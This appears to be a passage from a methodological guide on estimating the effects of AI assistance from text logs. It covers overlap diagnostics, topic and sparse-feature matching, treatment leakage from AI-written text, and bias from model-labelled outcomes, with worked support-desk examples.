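Estimated propensity scores may be extreme even when overlap is good. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden confounder, with good overlap. The analyst saw only a large number of sparse features related to that confounder. Many estimated scores fell below 0.03 or above 0.97, and the share of these extreme scores grew with the number of features. Better models or more data can fix extreme scores caused by estimation error, but not those that occur because the text really does determine the treatment.

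### Signs that too little is left to compare

Extreme weights are the easiest symptom to spot. In the doubly robust score, an untreated text that looked like the typical treated one above would count 3,326 times. Analysts measure the damage with the *effective sample size*, where $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 99 tickets have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 3.9, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from four equally weighted tickets. Analysts often respond by clipping the propensity scores, for instance by replacing everything above 0.97 with 0.97. Clipping caps the weights and narrows the interval, but it can add bias and doesn't create any comparable cases, so an analyst should report how many scores were clipped.

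Another check needs no outcomes at all. The analyst trains a classifier to predict the treatment from the representation and measures its error rate $R$ on texts not used in training. D'Amour and colleagues show that

$$P\big(\alpha \le e(Z) \le 1-\alpha\big) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

With the 100 features, the best possible classifier is wrong 2.2% of the time, so at most 22% of texts can have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9. The true share is 5.8%.

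*The Confounder Trap* derives the same bound and compares the classifier's error with the error that the true confounders would give. At the support desk, someone who knew only each ticket's difficulty would guess "no AI" for easy tickets and "AI" for hard ones, and would be wrong 22% of the time. A classifier that was wrong only 5% of the time must be using something besides difficulty, such as the region in the signature. An error well above 22% would suggest that the representation had lost information about difficulty, or that the classifier had failed to use it. In a real log nobody knows the right error rate, but an analyst who sees an error of 1% or 2% should expect an unreliable estimate.

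Matching and trimming drop cases that have no counterpart, so the analyst can see how many are lost. The estimate then applies only to the remaining cases, which may be unusual. D'Amour and colleagues warn that with very many features, an analyst may have to discard nearly the whole sample.

The hardest symptom to notice is an interval that is too narrow. If the nuisance models extrapolate poorly where treated and untreated cases don't overlap, the estimate can be wrong and still have a narrow interval. The analyst can't detect this from a real log, because the true effect is unknown, but can test for it with semi-synthetic data. The test keeps the real texts, simulates a treatment and an outcome with a known effect, and counts how often the 95% interval contains that effect. That share is the interval's *coverage*, and it should be about 95%.

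### Matching on topics

An older way to handle this conflict is to reduce each text to a few topics before comparing texts. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, fit a topic model that also estimates how treated and untreated texts differ in wording. They use the model to compute each text's topic shares and a score for how much its words resemble those of treated texts, then match treated texts with untreated ones that are similar on both.

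Matching only on topic or only on the probability of treatment can pair texts that aren't comparable. Roberts and colleagues study censorship on Chinese social media, where a post about a political protest and one about a holiday parade might both belong to a topic about public marches, although censors would treat them differently. Matching only on the probability of censorship could pair the protest post with pornography, because both may be equally likely to be censored.

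To match texts, they divide each variable into bins and require two texts to fall into the same bin on every variable. Their default for topics is two bins, for shares below and above 10%, but even these exclude most pairs when there are many topics. Finer topics or bins give closer matches but fewer of them, so the analyst still has to trade off sufficiency against overlap. One advantage over double machine learning is that people can read the matched texts side by side and judge whether they are alike.

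Roberts and colleagues tested topic matching on 3,201 articles about international relations. They simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether research assistants had labeled an article as quantitative, and hid that label from the method. The true effect was −0.2. Over 1,000 simulations, the raw comparison was off by 0.113 on average and topic matching by 0.022. Topic matching kept 393 of about 620 treated articles. Its intervals contained the true effect 83% of the time, compared with 55% for matching on topics alone and 46% for matching on the wording score alone.

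They also warn against adjusting for text that affects the outcome only through the treatment, because this can enlarge the bias from confounders that the text misses. For example, adjusting for the region in the signature removes differences in AI use between teams, which don't bias the estimate. Reasons that can bias it, such as how tired the agent was, then account for more of the remaining variation in AI use.

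### Sparse features instead of raw embeddings

*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, by Zhong, Keith and Field, compares topic matching with newer representations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that converts a text's embedding into a list of features, most of which are zero, and can approximately reconstruct the embedding from them. The version in the main tests has 128 features, at most 32 of which are nonzero for any one text.

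The researchers then look for a small subset of these features that predicts the treatment as well as all of them:

1. Put 70% of the texts in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. On the training set, fit a lasso that predicts the treatment, with a penalty so strong that it uses no features.
3. Weaken the penalty a little, so that the lasso picks up more features.
4. On the test set, check whether the full set of features predicts the treatment significantly better than the chosen ones. If it does, go back to step 3. If not, stop.

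They pass the chosen features either to double machine learning or to a matching procedure with bins like the one above.

To test this, they simulated treatments and outcomes for real texts, with a true effect of 2 for every text. Three tests used 18,331 posts from internet discussion groups. The confounder was whether a post was about computers in the first test, whether it was about religion in the second, and which of three classes it belonged to (computers, religion or anything else) in the third. The fourth test used 62,007 European Union legal documents, each of which can have several of five subject labels. Every label affected the outcome, and all but one also affected the treatment. The researchers ran each test 100 times. Given the confounders alone, every text had between a 50% and an 88% chance of treatment, so any serious lack of overlap had to come from the representation or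 from small numbers of texts with a particular combination of labels.

The table shows the average error and coverage for the three-class test and the legal documents. For matching, it also shows the share of treated texts with a match.

| Representation and method | Posts: error | Kept | Coverage | Laws: error | Kept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.157 | | 0% | 0.286 | | 0% |
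| Raw embedding, double machine learning | 0.191 | | 0% | 0.291 | | 0% |
| Topics, double machine learning | 0.080 | | 0% | 0.146 | | 0% |
| All sparse features, double machine learning | 0.054 | | 0% | 0.132 | | 0% |
| Topics, matching | 0.104 | 2.1% | 28% | 0.034 | 20.9% | 59% |
| All sparse features, matching | 0.021 | 0.3% | 95% | 0.034 | 0.25% | 92% |
| Chosen sparse features, matching | 0.027 | 4.8% | 77% | 0.031 | 0.4% | 91% |

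Adjusting for the raw embeddings was worse than not adjusting at all, in these two tests and in the other two. The autoencoder computed the sparse features from those same embeddings, so the embeddings contain all the information that the features do. The problem must therefore be in the estimation. The researchers used only linear regression for the outcome and penalized logistic regression for the treatment, and they suspect that such simple models learn more easily from sparse features. They expect that carefully chosen nuisance models could narrow the gap. The 0.191 result shows the risk of using an embedding without choosing the model carefully. It is little evidence about embeddings used with well-tuned neural networks, which Schulte and colleagues recommend for complex confounding.

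Double machine learning never produced an interval that contained the true effect, whatever the representation. With sparse features, its estimates for the posts were off by only 0.054, less than 3% of the effect, which would be accurate enough for many decisions. But the estimates hardly varied from one simulation to the next, so the intervals were too narrow to cover even that small an error.

Matching on all the sparse features gave valid intervals and small errors, but it discarded almost all the posts. In the three-class test, it kept only 0.3% of the treated posts, or about 40. This did no harm in the simulation because the effect was the same for every text. In a real log, an AI might help far more with some tickets than with others, so an estimate from 40 tickets that happen to have close matches could be very misleading about the rest.

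When a subset of features was chosen, more texts could usually be matched, but the estimate sometimes got worse. In the religion test, choosing a subset raised the share of treated posts kept from 0.4% to 82%, but the error also rose from 0.006 to 0.039, and coverage fell from 92% to 70%.

The results for the legal documents are more mixed. Topic matching was about as accurate as matching on sparse features and kept far more documents, although its coverage was only 59%. Double machine learning removed only about half of the bias even with sparse features. The researchers found that its outcome model had not converged and that some combinations of labels had too few treated or untreated documents for a good comparison. They don't know why matching did so much better with the same features.

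The ranking also depends on the seemingly minor choice of where to set the boundaries between bins, and an analyst with real data wouldn't know which boundary to prefer. Moving one boundary from the median of a feature's positive values to the 80th percentile cut the error of topic matching in the three-class test from 0.104 to 0.026 and raised its coverage from 28% to 98%. On the legal documents, the same change lowered topic matching's coverage from 59% to 7%. Matching on sparse features was less sensitive to the change.

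Sparse features allow checks that a raw embedding does not. The researchers had a language model describe the texts in which each chosen feature was active. In the three-class test, the procedure chose a feature for Bible references in all 100 simulations and one for computer hardware standards in 99. If none of the chosen features had resembled a plausible confounder, there would have been reason to distrust the estimate. When the researchers reduced the autoencoder to 32 features, the procedure chose nearly all of them in the more complex tests, which suggests that 32 were too few.

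Zhang and Cai propose a check for any reduced representation. The analyst predicts the treatment and the outcome from the representation, then checks whether the two residuals are related. If they are, then under Zhang and Cai's assumptions about the noise in the outcome, the representation has lost information needed for the estimate. Unrelated residuals don't rule out such a loss.

### Keeping only what predicts the outcome

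The lasso selects features that predict the treatment, so it would keep the region in the signature. One could instead keep only the features that predict the outcome, which are enough for adjustment as long as the text contains the confounders.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, reduce each text to just two numbers, the expected outcome with the treatment and without it:

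$$\eta(W) = \big(E[Y \mid T=0, W],\; E[Y \mid T=1, W]\big)$$

They developed this method for a harder problem, estimating the effect of a property of the text itself, such as the politeness of an email. The full text always determines that treatment, so adjusting for all of it is impossible. The same idea helps with the region. Two tickets of equal difficulty have the same expected outcomes whatever the signature shows, so they become comparable again. Estimating a propensity score from two numbers is also much easier than from 768.

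Imai and Nakamura use a less drastic reduction. They start from the internal state of a language model that is repeating the text. For Llama 3 this is a list of 4,096 numbers, $R$. A neural network then learns a smaller function of it, $f(R)$, which they call a *deconfounder*. It has to be outcome-mean sufficient, meaning that it predicts the average outcome as well as the full internal state does:

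$$E[Y \mid T, R] = E[Y \mid T, f(R)]$$

The network compresses $R$ to $f(R)$, which has 512 numbers in the application with Llama 3, and then predicts the outcome from $f(R)$ and the treatment. It compresses treated and untreated texts in the same way. Training rewards only accurate predictions of the outcome, so it doesn't encourage the network to keep details that predict only the treatment. A separate network estimates the propensity score from $f(R)$, and double machine learning combines the outcome predictions with the propensity scores. The analyst can add ordinary columns, such as dates, to both models.

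The size of the deconfounder network matters. In a simulation with 5,000 cases, 16 of 4,096 numbers completely determined the treatment, and the other 4,080 determined the confounders. Adjusting for all 4,096 therefore left no overlap, while adjusting for only the confounders would have preserved it. Over 200 runs, the intervals from a deconfounder of suitable size covered the true effect 96.5% of the time. Coverage fell to 76% when the deconfounder was too large, because it retained information from the 16 numbers that determined the treatment. Double machine learning on all 4,096 numbers had 56% coverage, though it used random forests, which perform poorly with many embeddings anyway.

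These results make the method look a little better than it is, because Imai and Nakamura chose the suitable size knowing how they had generated the data. For real data, they recommend picking the network that best predicts outcomes for texts not used in training. The intervals that covered the true effect as often as they should were also wide. Even the best version had an average error of 1.7, when the true effect was 1.

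Vafa and colleagues warn that a network trained only on the outcome may drop a confounder that barely affects that outcome, like the log files in the earlier example. Gui and Veitch guard against this by also training their language model to predict the treatment. Imai and Nakamura object that this encourages the model to keep the information that destroys overlap. Which risk is greater depends on whether the text contains more weak confounders or more details that predict only the treatment, and an analyst usually can't tell.

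### What the choice did to one estimate

Imai and Nakamura applied their method to the censorship data that Roberts and colleagues had studied with topic matching. The analyses estimate how censoring one post affects the same user over the next four weeks. They adjust for the text, the date, and the user's earlier posting and censorship. The table gives the estimated change in the share of later posts that censors removed, in the share that went missing for unclear reasons (the user may have deleted them), and in the number of posts.

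| Representation | Censored | Missing | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, with matching | +0.4 points | +5.0 points | +11.5 |
| Llama 3 | +1.2 points | +6.5 points | −16.2 |
| Gemma 3 | +1.1 points | +7.0 points | −14.4 |
| Qwen3 embedding | +1.0 points | +5.3 points | −16.4 |
| Qwen3 embedding, also trained to predict censorship | +0.7 points | +5.8 points | −18.0 |
| Sentence-BERT | −4.9 points | +4.9 points | −23.0 |
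| Sentence-BERT, also trained to predict censorship | +0.8 points | +6.4 points | −23.9 |

Roberts and colleagues used topic matching, which kept only 879 of the 75,324 posts, and found no sign that censorship made users post less. Imai and Nakamura used Llama 3 and all the posts, and found that it did. The results are compatible because the interval around the matching estimate of +11.5 extends about 81 posts in each direction. The interval around the Llama 3 estimate extends about 5.

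Imai and Nakamura take the reversed sign with Sentence-BERT as evidence that the quality of the representation matters. But the interval, about −10.2 to +0.4 points, includes small positive effects, and the standard error is more than 50 times as large as with Llama 3. The same embedding gave +0.8 points when the network also learned to predict censorship, so missing information alone can't explain the reversal. An unstable fit probably contributed.

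With the Qwen3 embedding, training the network to predict censorship as well as the outcome lowered the estimated effect by 30%, from 1.0 to 0.7 points. The extra task may have recovered confounders that the outcome-only network had dropped, which would make 0.7 closer to the truth, or it may have reduced overlap and made the estimate worse. Both estimates have standard errors below 0.05 points, so we can't tell from their intervals which one is wrong.

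## What goes wrong when the text was written after the AI became involved?

In the censorship study, each post was written before any censor saw it, so censorship could not have changed its wording. Most of a support transcript, however, is written after the agent opens the AI assistant, and the assistant may have written some of it. An analyst who adjusts for the whole transcript is therefore adjusting partly for what the AI did.

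Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, call this problem *treatment leakage*. With $U$ for the confounders that the text is supposed to reveal and $W$ for the text, they define it as

$$W \not\perp T \mid U$$

Text written after the AI became involved depends on the treatment, even among cases with the same confounders. For example, if two tickets are equally hard, the AI may still have made the transcript of one of them longer or more polite.

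The formula alone doesn't show what caused what. The region in a customer's email signature, which predicted the treatment in an earlier example, would also satisfy it, even though the AI can't change the signature. Daoud and colleagues are mainly concerned with text that the treatment has changed, which can bias an estimate even if the AI was assigned at random.

### How leakage biases an estimate

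Adjusting for text written after the AI became involved can remove part of the real effect from the estimate, create a false link between the AI and the outcome, or leave no comparable cases.

To see how an effect can disappear, suppose agents use AI on 500 of 1,000 tickets, chosen at random so that there is no confounding. The AI raises the share of tickets with a clear first answer from 40% to 80%. Agents resolve 90% of tickets with a clear first answer and 60% of the others, whether or not they use the AI.

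| First answer | With AI | Resolved | Without AI | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 360 (90%) | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Not clear | 100 | 60 (60%) | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| All | 500 | 420 (84%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The bottom row shows the true effect, 12 percentage points. But an analyst who adjusts for the clarity of the transcript compares clear answers with clear ones and unclear answers with unclear ones, and finds an effect of zero. The AI helps only by making answers clearer, so holding clarity fixed removes the whole benefit from the estimate. If the AI also raised the resolution rate by 3 points at any given level of clarity, the true effect would be 15 points and the adjusted estimate would be 3.

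The estimate of zero measures only how much the AI would help if it left the clarity of answers unchanged, and even then it is correct only if nothing else influences both clarity and resolution. The next example shows what happens when something else does.

Suppose the AI has no effect on resolution and is again assigned at random to half of 2,000 tickets. Half the tickets in each group are easy and half are hard, but the log doesn't record which. Agents resolve 90% of easy tickets and 50% of hard ones. Easy tickets always get a clear first answer. Hard tickets get a clear first answer half the time with the AI and never without it.

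Among tickets with a clear answer, those handled without AI are all easy, and agents resolve 90% of them. A third of those handled with AI are hard, so agents resolve only 76.7%. Tickets without a clear answer are all hard, and agents resolve 50% of them with or without AI. Averaging the differences over all tickets gives 0.625 × (−13.3) + 0.375 × 0 = −8.3 points, so a harmless AI appears to lower the resolution rate.

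An answer can be clear because the ticket was easy or because the AI helped. Among clear answers, those written without the AI are therefore more likely to have come from easy tickets. Statisticians call a shared effect like clarity a *collider*, and adjusting for it links its causes even when they were unrelated. Adjusting for difficulty as well would remove this link, but the analyst needs the transcript only because the difficulty is unknown.

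Leakage can also destroy overlap. If a transcript contains a line such as "suggested by the assistant", no ticket handled without AI has a similar transcript. Once the AI has contributed to the text, one such clue may be enough to reveal the treatment, which could otherwise take the hundred weak clues described earlier.

### What ChatGPT changed in an email

AI also changes text that carries no such label. In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave a random half of several hundred professionals access to ChatGPT for a writing task. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) reanalyzed 138 of the resulting texts, all company-wide emails that managers and human-resources professionals wrote about a sensitive topic.

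Carlson used a sparse autoencoder to record which of 5,435 features each email contained, then tested whether access to ChatGPT changed how often each feature appeared. Carlson found changes in 128 features using a procedure with at most a 5% chance of producing five or more false findings, and in 46 using a stricter procedure with at most a 5% chance of producing any.

Emails by people with access were more likely to contain the phrase "I hope this email finds you well", which accounted for three of the 128 features. They were also more likely to contain "we believe", "additionally", and expressions of understanding, reassurance or collaboration. Greetings beginning with "Good" were rarer, as were exclamation marks at the ends of sentences and informal uses of words like "so", "get" and "go".

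These changes could bias an estimate in different ways. The stock phrase helps identify who used ChatGPT, which reduces overlap. Carlson suggests that the warmer and more formal tone may partly explain why graders in the original experiment gave higher marks to work done with ChatGPT. If so, an analyst who adjusted for tone would remove that part of the effect.

The count of 128 is an incomplete measure of the leakage. The test had only 138 emails, so it would have missed many smaller changes, and about a fifth of the people with access in the original experiment didn't use ChatGPT. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, and newer models probably have different stock phrases.

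### Why conversations are harder than documents

An analysis of support chats can still suffer from leakage if it keeps only the customer's messages, because customers respond to what they read. In Alibaba's randomized experiment, Ni and colleagues found that the assistant led customers to write shorter and simpler messages, send brief replies of agreement more often, and send fewer pictures. Agents used the assistant mainly at the start of a chat, while identifying the problem and proposing a solution, but customers still wrote differently when they confirmed the result at the end.

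Suppose an analyst treats the number of pictures in a ticket as a sign of how hard the problem is. Because the AI reduces that number, tickets with two pictures will tend to be harder if they were handled with AI than if they were handled without it. Comparing the two groups makes the AI look worse than it is.

The AI can also change other parts of a chat in ways that mislead an analyst. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers' messages became more positive after agents got an AI assistant, and found suggestive evidence that less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. An analyst who used writing style to adjust for skill might then compare weaker agents who had the AI with stronger agents who didn't.

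Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, provide a framework for such cases. They consider a person $i$ and an AI that take turns. $A_{it}$ is the AI's message at turn $t$ and $R_{it}$ is the person's. If the AI speaks first, the *history* before its message at turn $t$ is

$$H_{it} = (A_{i0}, R_{i1}, A_{i1}, R_{i2}, \dots, R_{it})$$

The AI's *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule that turns each history into the next message. It covers the choice of model, its instructions and its settings. Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, the policy gives a probability for each possible message:

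$$A_{it} \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid H_{it})$$

A researcher can assign the chatbot's policy, but the resulting conversation also depends on the user. Fresh and Shin illustrate this with a study of attitudes toward democratic institutions that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A therapist and an internet troll both get the uncivil one. The therapist calms the exchange, while the troll escalates it by replying with an insult. The personal traits that shape these conversations may also affect the users' attitudes toward democracy.

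The experiment therefore identifies the effect of getting the uncivil chatbot, averaged over all the conversations people have with it, rather than the effect of having an uncivil conversation. An analyst who compared polite with hostile transcripts would again be comparing different kinds of people.

The same problem arises with a simple feature like conversation length. Suppose a company gives a chatbot to a random group of customers. Persistent customers solve 80% of their problems and impatient ones 50%, however long they talk to it. If persistent customers account for three quarters of the long conversations and one quarter of the short ones, 72.5% of long conversations will end in a solution, compared with 57.5% of short ones. Length appears to add 15 percentage points, although it has no effect.

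Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of use from the effect of access by assuming that access affected the outcome only through use. A similar assumption would be much less plausible for a feature of the conversation, such as the chatbot's civility. A chatbot instructed to be civil may also seem more expert or encourage longer conversations, and either could affect the outcome.

### Which text is safe for which effect

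Which text is safe to adjust for depends on the effect the analyst wants to estimate. The table applies Fresh and Shin's distinctions to adjustment. The treatment could not have affected text that is safe in this sense, but that text may still miss some confounders.

| Effect wanted | Safe text | Does random assignment of the AI identify the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an AI | Text from before the person had access or expected it | Yes |
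| One chatbot instead of another | Text from before the person could react to the choice of chatbot | Yes |
| One AI reply instead of another at turn $t$ | The history $H_{it}$, including earlier AI replies | No |
| One feature of that reply, such as its length | The history $H_{it}$ | No |
| The whole conversation | Text from before the conversation | No |

Adjusting for earlier AI replies can bias an estimate of the effect of access to the AI, because access causes those replies. But they can be confounders when the analyst is estimating the effect of a later reply. Suppose a chatbot has already given two wrong answers. The user's complaint may prompt a longer third answer, and the problem is also less likely to be solved after two failures. An analyst who didn't adjust for the first two answers could wrongly conclude that longer answers make a solution less likely.

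Adjusting for the history is enough if, among people with the same history, the AI's next reply is unrelated to how they would respond to each possible reply. With $a$ for one such reply, the condition is

$$A_{it} \perp Y_i(H_{it}, a) \mid H_{it}$$

This is most plausible when the AI's reply depends only on the logged conversation and chance. A user's impatience can then influence the reply only through words the analyst can also read, much as the Utah judges could learn about defendants only from the files. Fresh and Shin are more doubtful. They expect the available history to often miss traits that influence both later messages and the outcome, such as a person's changing beliefs or engagement.

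Even with a complete history, an analyst will hardly ever find two people who got different replies after exactly the same exchange, because nearly every long conversation is unique. Fresh and Shin suggest comparing histories that have similar summaries $S_{it} = \phi(H_{it})$. The summary could be an embedding or a few labels such as topic and tone, but like any other representation, it must keep the confounders.

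They also suggest choosing the AI's reply at random at certain points in the conversation. This makes replies comparable at those points, though the result may not apply elsewhere. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of a single feature such as length, because a longer reply may also be more detailed and more cautious.

### Applying the timing rule

The rule of keeping only text from before the treatment is simple, but the right cutoff depends on how people work.

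In a support chat, the customer's opening message is usually safe to use when estimating the effect of giving agents an AI assistant. On Taobao, customers talk to a chatbot before they reach a human agent. That exchange is also safe to use, even though an AI wrote half of it, because it takes place before the agent's assistant is involved.

If the treatment is the chatbot itself, it may affect even the customer's opening message. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had a language model rate customers' messages to human agents and to chatbots. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar. The two sets of messages did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were. Customers may write less carefully when they know they are talking to a machine, in which case the treatment has changed their words before the chatbot says anything.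 But customers were not randomly assigned to humans or chatbots, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of customers or problems that each channel handled.

The results suggest that an analyst comparing the two channels might do better to extract facts from the message, such as the product and the number of failed fixes, than to use an embedding that also captures its style. Extracting facts would reduce the leakage only if customers state the same facts in both channels.

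If an agent turns to the AI ten minutes into a chat, the cutoff moves to that moment. The analyst should compare this chat with others that had also gone ten minutes without AI, using only the first ten minutes of each. If the full text of the chats without AI were used, it would be longer, and one could tell from length alone which chats used AI.

In a coding session, a developer who works without an AI agent writes no prompts, so the existence of a prompt shows that an agent was used. If the question is the effect of using an agent, the safe text is the description of the bug or feature written before anyone began work, along with the code as it stood then. A pull request's description is unsafe because the agent may have written it and it describes the finished work. If the question is the effect of using one model instead of another, the first prompt can be safe if the developer wrote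 it without knowing which model would answer. Later prompts respond to the agent's output, so they aren't safe for either question.

Suppose an AI listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note, and a hospital wants to know whether this improves care. The note contains symptoms an analyst would like to adjust for, but the AI has influenced which symptoms the note mentions and how it describes them. The referral letter, the nurse's intake notes and notes from visits before the hospital introduced the AI are safe to use. The note's timestamp can mislead, because a doctor may open a note before the visit and finish it afterwards, and the log may record only one of those times. Daoud and colleagues also warn that health records can refer to the past and the future in the same passage.

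Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may have learned how to phrase requests, started to bring it different tasks, or come to rely on it. The first prompt of today's session already reflects these changes. An analyst estimating the effect of today's session can safely adjust for them, and it is worth doing so. But the changes are part of the effect of the whole year, so an analyst estimating that effect should not adjust for them and needs text from before the person started using AI.

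Whether text reflects a cause of AI use or an effect of it matters most for outcomes that change slowly, such as wellbeing. If a user's messages in the twelfth month express loneliness, the loneliness may have led the person to use the chatbot more, or heavy use may have made the person lonelier. Adjusting for those messages could remove part of the effect, but ignoring them could leave confounding. A log that starts on the day the person joined can't show which came first.

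When a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, people assigned to it don't all get the same treatment. Two users may send the same first prompt and get different replies for reasons that don't appear in the session's transcript. Fresh and Shin therefore require that a policy not depend on previous conversations.

### Cutting and cleaning the text

If every message has a reliable timestamp, the simplest remedy is to use only the text written before treatment. This prevents leakage through later text, but it can also remove information about confounders. For example, a customer may not mention until the eighth minute that two fixes have already failed. The full transcript may capture the difficulty of the case more accurately, which can remove much more of the bias, but it may also contain more of what the AI changed.

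An analyst can instead try to remove only the affected passages, an approach Daoud and colleagues call *text distillation*. This works best when the text is *separable*, meaning that no passage reflects both the treatment and the confounders. A ticket with an AI summary at the end may be separable. Text is not separable when the AI has changed the tone of the whole document, as ChatGPT seems to have done with the emails.

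Daoud and colleagues tested distillation on 10,000 documents that they generated with GPT-2, an early language model. The invented treatment was an International Monetary Fund loan program, and the hidden confounder was a country's political situation. Each document had 20 paragraphs. On average, four reflected the treatment, four reflected the confounder, and 12 reflected neither. The true effect was 5. All the estimates below also adjust for three ordinary variables.

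| What the analyst adjusts for | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The confounder itself | 5.5 | 3.4 to 7.6 |
| No text | −2.3 | −4.2 to −0.1 |
| The full text | −7.0 | −9.4 to −4.6 |
| The text without paragraphs about the treatment | 3.5 | 1.2 to 5.8 |
| The text without paragraphs about the treatment or the confounder | −2.9 | −5.1 to −0.6 |

Adjusting for the full text gave an error of 12.0, compared with 7.3 when the text was ignored. The documents had no influence on the outcome in this simulation, so the adjustment can't have removed an effect that ran through them. The estimated propensity scores clustered near 0 and 1, which suggests that lost overlap caused most of the increase in error.

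Removing only the paragraphs that contained the leakage brought the estimate much closer to the truth, but the researchers could do this only because they had generated each paragraph and knew what it reflected. When they also removed the paragraphs about the confounder, the estimate was about as bad as one made without the text. This was a single simulation with deliberately strong leakage, so the sizes of the errors don't carry over to real logs. Daoud and colleagues conclude that analysts who can't remove the leakage may be better off not adjusting for the text.

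*The Confounder Trap* reports a similar result for a method that erases from a representation everything a linear model could use to predict the treatment. In 1,000 simulations with a true effect of 0.5, the unadjusted estimate was too high by 0.110 on average. The adjusted estimate after erasure was too high by exactly the same amount, because confounders also predict the treatment and the method had erased them too. Deleting only the words that defined the treatment reduced the average error to about 0.009.

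That study looked at treatments that are properties of the text, such as positive wording, for which a researcher can list the relevant words. But nobody has a complete list of the words that an AI assistant changes. The study also shows that if only treated texts contain words to mask, the masks reveal the treatment. A support transcript with the AI's suggestions replaced by "[removed]" would have the same problem.

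### Why a prediction test cannot identify leakage

Training a classifier that successfully predicts the treatment from the text doesn't prove leakage. Leaked text predicts the treatment, but so does text that reveals a confounder, which the analyst needs.

The example with clear first answers shows that the two can look identical. Every number in that table could stay the same if "clear" instead described the customer's first message, which the agent read before deciding whether to use the AI. In this version, agents used the AI on 400 of the 600 tickets with clear messages and on 100 of the 400 others. They resolved 90% of tickets with clear messages and 60% of the rest, and the AI made no difference. The raw gap of 12 points is then entirely due to confounding, and the adjusted estimate of zero is correct.

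In both versions, someone who guesses "AI" for clear text and "no AI" for the rest will be wrong 30% of the time. Every count in the table is the same, but the true effect is 12 points in one version and zero in the other. No classifier or other calculation based on these counts can tell the two apart, so the analyst has to know who wrote the text and when.

Giving the classifier the text of a chat minute by minute doesn't solve the problem either. If the classifier's accuracy jumps when agents turn to the AI, the AI may have changed the text, or the customer may have just revealed something that made the agent want help.

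The test becomes informative when access to the AI is randomized, because confounders then can't predict the treatment. If a classifier could use customers' messages in Alibaba's experiment to predict better than chance which agents had access, the assistant must have influenced those messages. The analyst would have to test the classifier on agents it had not seen in training, because it could otherwise succeed by recognizing individual agents' chats.

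An organization that has run even a small experiment could use it to find out which features of its transcripts the AI changes, as Carlson did with the emails, and then leave those features out when analyzing its ordinary logs. However, a small experiment will miss subtle changes, and some of the features it identifies may also carry information about confounders. The organization would also need to repeat the experiment when it changed the model, since a new model may change different features.

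## What if the treatment and the outcome are also read from the text?

So far the text has described only the circumstances of a case, while other columns of the log recorded whether anyone used AI and whether the work succeeded. Many logs lack one or both of those columns. A finished document seldom shows whether its author used AI, and a chat often ends before the user has tried the chatbot's answer. An analyst can have a classifier or a language model fill in the missing columns, much as models estimated how long tasks would have taken without AI in the time-savings studies. But these labels contain errors, which can make a real effect look smaller or make an effect appear where there is none.

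### Errors that shrink an effect

Suppose the support desk's log doesn't record whether agents resolved a ticket, so a language model labels each ticket from its transcript. It correctly labels 90% of resolved tickets and mislabels 10% of unresolved ones as resolved, with or without AI. If the true resolution rate is $p$, the measured rate is $0.1 + 0.8p$, so every difference between two rates shrinks to 80% of its true size, and the AI's effect of 5 percentage points is measured as 4.

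Random errors in the treatment label also shrink the estimated effect, especially if few people use AI. Suppose the true effect is 5 points, and a detector catches 70% of AI-assisted tickets and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If agents use AI on half of otherwise similar tickets, 87.5% of flagged tickets and 25% of unflagged ones involve AI. Comparing the two groups then gives 62.5% of the true effect, or 3.1 points. If agents use AI on only 5% of tickets, most flags are false and the estimate falls to 1.3 points.

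Errors like these can hide an effect, but they can't create or reverse one as long as the labels are better than guesses. When the errors in one column are related to the other column, they can create or reverse an effect.

### A judge that overrates fluent prose

Suppose agents use an AI on 1,000 of 2,000 tickets, chosen at random. The AI makes their messages more fluent and confident, but agents resolve 70% of tickets with or without it. A language model judging the transcripts correctly labels 95% of resolved tickets in both groups, but it also labels many unresolved tickets in the AI group as resolved because the messages sound confident.

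| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved and judged resolved | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Unresolved but judged resolved | 120 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| All judged resolved | 785 (78.5%) | 695 (69.5%) |

The AI appears to raise the resolution rate by 9 points. The judge is right about 89% of all tickets, which many analysts would consider good enough. With $\hat Y$ for the judged outcome and $Y$ for the true one, the bias is the difference in average error between the groups:

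$$E[\hat Y - Y \mid T=1] - E[\hat Y - Y \mid T=0]$$

Here that is 8.5 − (−0.5) = 9 points. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) gives the general version of this formula for regressions and points out that high accuracy alone guarantees nothing about its result.

There is some evidence that the link between polished writing and quality changes when an AI helps with the writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among preprints apparently written without AI, but with a lower chance among those apparently written with it. A judge that treated complex prose as a sign of quality would therefore tend to overrate the AI-assisted preprints.

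The danger is greater if one model labels both the treatment and the outcome from the same text. If the model treats polished writing as a sign of both AI use and success, its labels for the two will be correlated, even if neither is related to polish.

### Detecting AI use from writing style

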